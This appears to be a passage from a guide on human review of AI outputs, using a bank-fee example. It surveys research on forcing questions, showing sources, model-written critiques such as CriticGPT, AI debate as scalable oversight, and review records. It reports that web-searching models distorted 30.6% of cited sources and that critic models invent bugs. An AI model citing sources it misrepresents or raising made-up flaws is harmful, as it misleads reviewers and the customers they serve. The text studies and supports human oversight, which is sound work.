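Asking people pointed questions is another form of cognitive forcing, but the evidence for it is weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People asked about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts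 than people asked the what-if questions.

According to the abstract, the assumption questions reduced overreliance most effectively, but neither kind of question made a significant difference compared with no questions. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, the odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with no questions. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although the group given them accepted the largest number of flawed drafts.

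At the bank, answering first helps only if the reviewer looks up the fee. If he writes €2 from memory, the assistant's answer will seem to confirm it, and he may be even harder to correct because he has already committed to an answer.

### Showing the evidence

The bank could also show the reviewer a source beside each claim. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model. Participants didn't know that half of the model's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

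| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted (*m*) | Correct answers rejected (*f*) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78% | 33% | 0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 68% | 27% | 1.08 |
| Answer and explanation | 83% | 22% | 0.94 |
| All three | 77% | 20% | 1.04 |

Sources lowered both error rates, but explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. The multipliers are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help.

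Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. When there was no explanation, including links also raised people's confidence after a wrong answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

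Members of the public open sources even less often. Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when the page had an AI summary, and in 15% when it didn't. Only about 1% clicked on a link inside the summary, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. These people were searching for information, though, and weren't paid to check it.

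The links in the experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Citations from real assistants are less dependable. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 761,495 citations by ten web-searching models and found that 30.6% distorted their sources. A reviewer who assumes that a link supports the claim would often be wrong, so sources could raise the miss rate if reviewers don't read them.

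One remedy is to show the evidence itself on the screen. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with sources when evidence appeared in place, for example in a drop-down panel, than when they had to follow a link. The bank could show the whole section on foreign withdrawals beside the assistant's reply, not just the line about 2%.

### Criticism written by a model

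A critic is a language model that reads an answer and describes what is wrong with it, which gives the reviewer a specific objection to check. If the critic writes "The schedule sets a minimum of €3", the reviewer can confirm it in a minute. Without the critic, the reviewer might take much longer to notice that the answer left out the minimum, or might never notice.

OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tested this with summaries. People who saw a model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, and took little extra time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were more serious. People who saw the criticisms also rated the summaries lower, but that alone doesn't show that they judged better, since invented criticisms would lower ratings too.

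In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) measured both effects on code at OpenAI. They paid contractors to put subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the programs, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained to write criticisms, caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints.

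McAleese and colleagues found that a critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to make a false claim. They could make the critic write longer or shorter criticisms, but they didn't know which balance between catching bugs and avoiding false claims was best.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, which reduces false alarms but does little about bugs CriticGPT has missed.

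Suppose the bank's assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. A critic objects to 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the correct ones, and the reviewer checks only those 170 objections against the fee schedule. If he upholds 90% of the valid objections and 10% of the invalid ones, he rejects 72 wrong answers and 9 correct ones. His miss rate is 28% and his false alarm rate is 1%. If he trusted every objection, he would miss only 20% of the errors but reject 10% of the correct answers. In both cases, the 20 errors the critic overlooked reach customers.

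OpenAI also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. If it reported problems in a quarter of all the answers, 24% of those would also be 6% of the total. The result still shows that some "flawless" answers had serious flaws, and that a critic can show reviewers where to look.

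Those critics are old now, and current models should find more real errors, but people won't necessarily make better use of what a better model writes. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted someone's income or whether an offender would commit another crime, with an AI recommendation for each case. Adding an analysis written by a language model didn't significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong recommendations. The analysis wasn't a criticism of the recommendation, which may be why it didn't help.

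Everett and colleagues' trial is more encouraging, though there the model criticised doctors' answers instead of another model's text. After the doctors had written their answers, the model compared them with its own analysis and commented on where the two agreed and disagreed. The doctors' average score rose from 75% to 82%. For the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The benefit may have come from the model's answers as much as from its criticisms, because the doctors saw both.

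### Letting two models argue

A single critic may persuade the reviewer of something false. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each can point out mistakes in the other's case, and the hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. McAleese and colleagues point out that many debate experiments use multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judge hasn't read.

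Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used such stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges did so 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. A judge who chose wrongly both accepted a wrong answer and rejected a right one, so the human judges' miss rate and false alarm rate, averaged over the questions, were both 12% with a debate and 40% without one.

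The baseline was easy to beat because judges without a debate had neither the story nor any quotations from it. Part of the gain must have come simply from seeing evidence.

Other settings gave worse results. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave readers arguments for two competing answers, followed by counterarguments. Readers who saw them answered about as accurately as readers who didn't. Human writers wrote these arguments, so a modern model might argue better.

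Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics questions, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

At the bank, one model could quote the 2% charge to support €2, and the other could quote the minimum to support €3. A reviewer who saw both quotations would probably choose correctly. But someone first has to propose €3. If the debate were between €2 and €4, the reviewer might pick one even though both are wrong. Reading the fee schedule is also quicker than reading the debate if the reviewer already has the schedule open.

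### What a reviewer should record

In her 1982 paper on non-testable programs, Weyuker wanted the documentation to state how testers had determined that the results were correct. If a log contains only "okay", nobody can tell whether the reviewer looked up the fee or merely found €2 plausible.

For the assistant's reply, which also said that the fee appears on the next statement, a useful record might look like this:

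| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | The exact reply, with the question, date and model version |
| Verdict | Rejected: the fee is €3 |
| Evidence | Current fee schedule, foreign withdrawals, 2% charge and €3 minimum |
| Method | Worked out the fee before reading the reply |
| Help used | A critic objected that the reply left out a conversion charge; the schedule has none, so dismissed |
| Not checked | Whether the fee appears on the next statement |

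The evidence a reviewer cites matters more than his account of his reasoning. Kaner describes experiments in which people sorted things into categories and explained the rule behind each choice. Their stated rules predicted their choices poorly, and similarity to earlier examples predicted them better. A reviewer may likewise sincerely write "fee is in line with our charges" when the answer only resembled others he had accepted. A colleague can't repeat that judgement, but if the reviewer cites the page of the fee schedule he used, she can open it and redo the calculation.

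Recording the version of the schedule also lets the bank see which verdicts it has to revisit when its fees change. If it records both dismissed and upheld objections, it can check whether reviewers are dismissing valid ones, which would raise the miss rate, or upholding invalid ones, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

Besides "accepted" and "rejected", the form needs a third verdict, "not checked", for replies the reviewer has read but not compared with anything. The manager might then learn that, of 895 replies sent to customers, reviewers had compared 300 with the fee schedule and only read the other 595.
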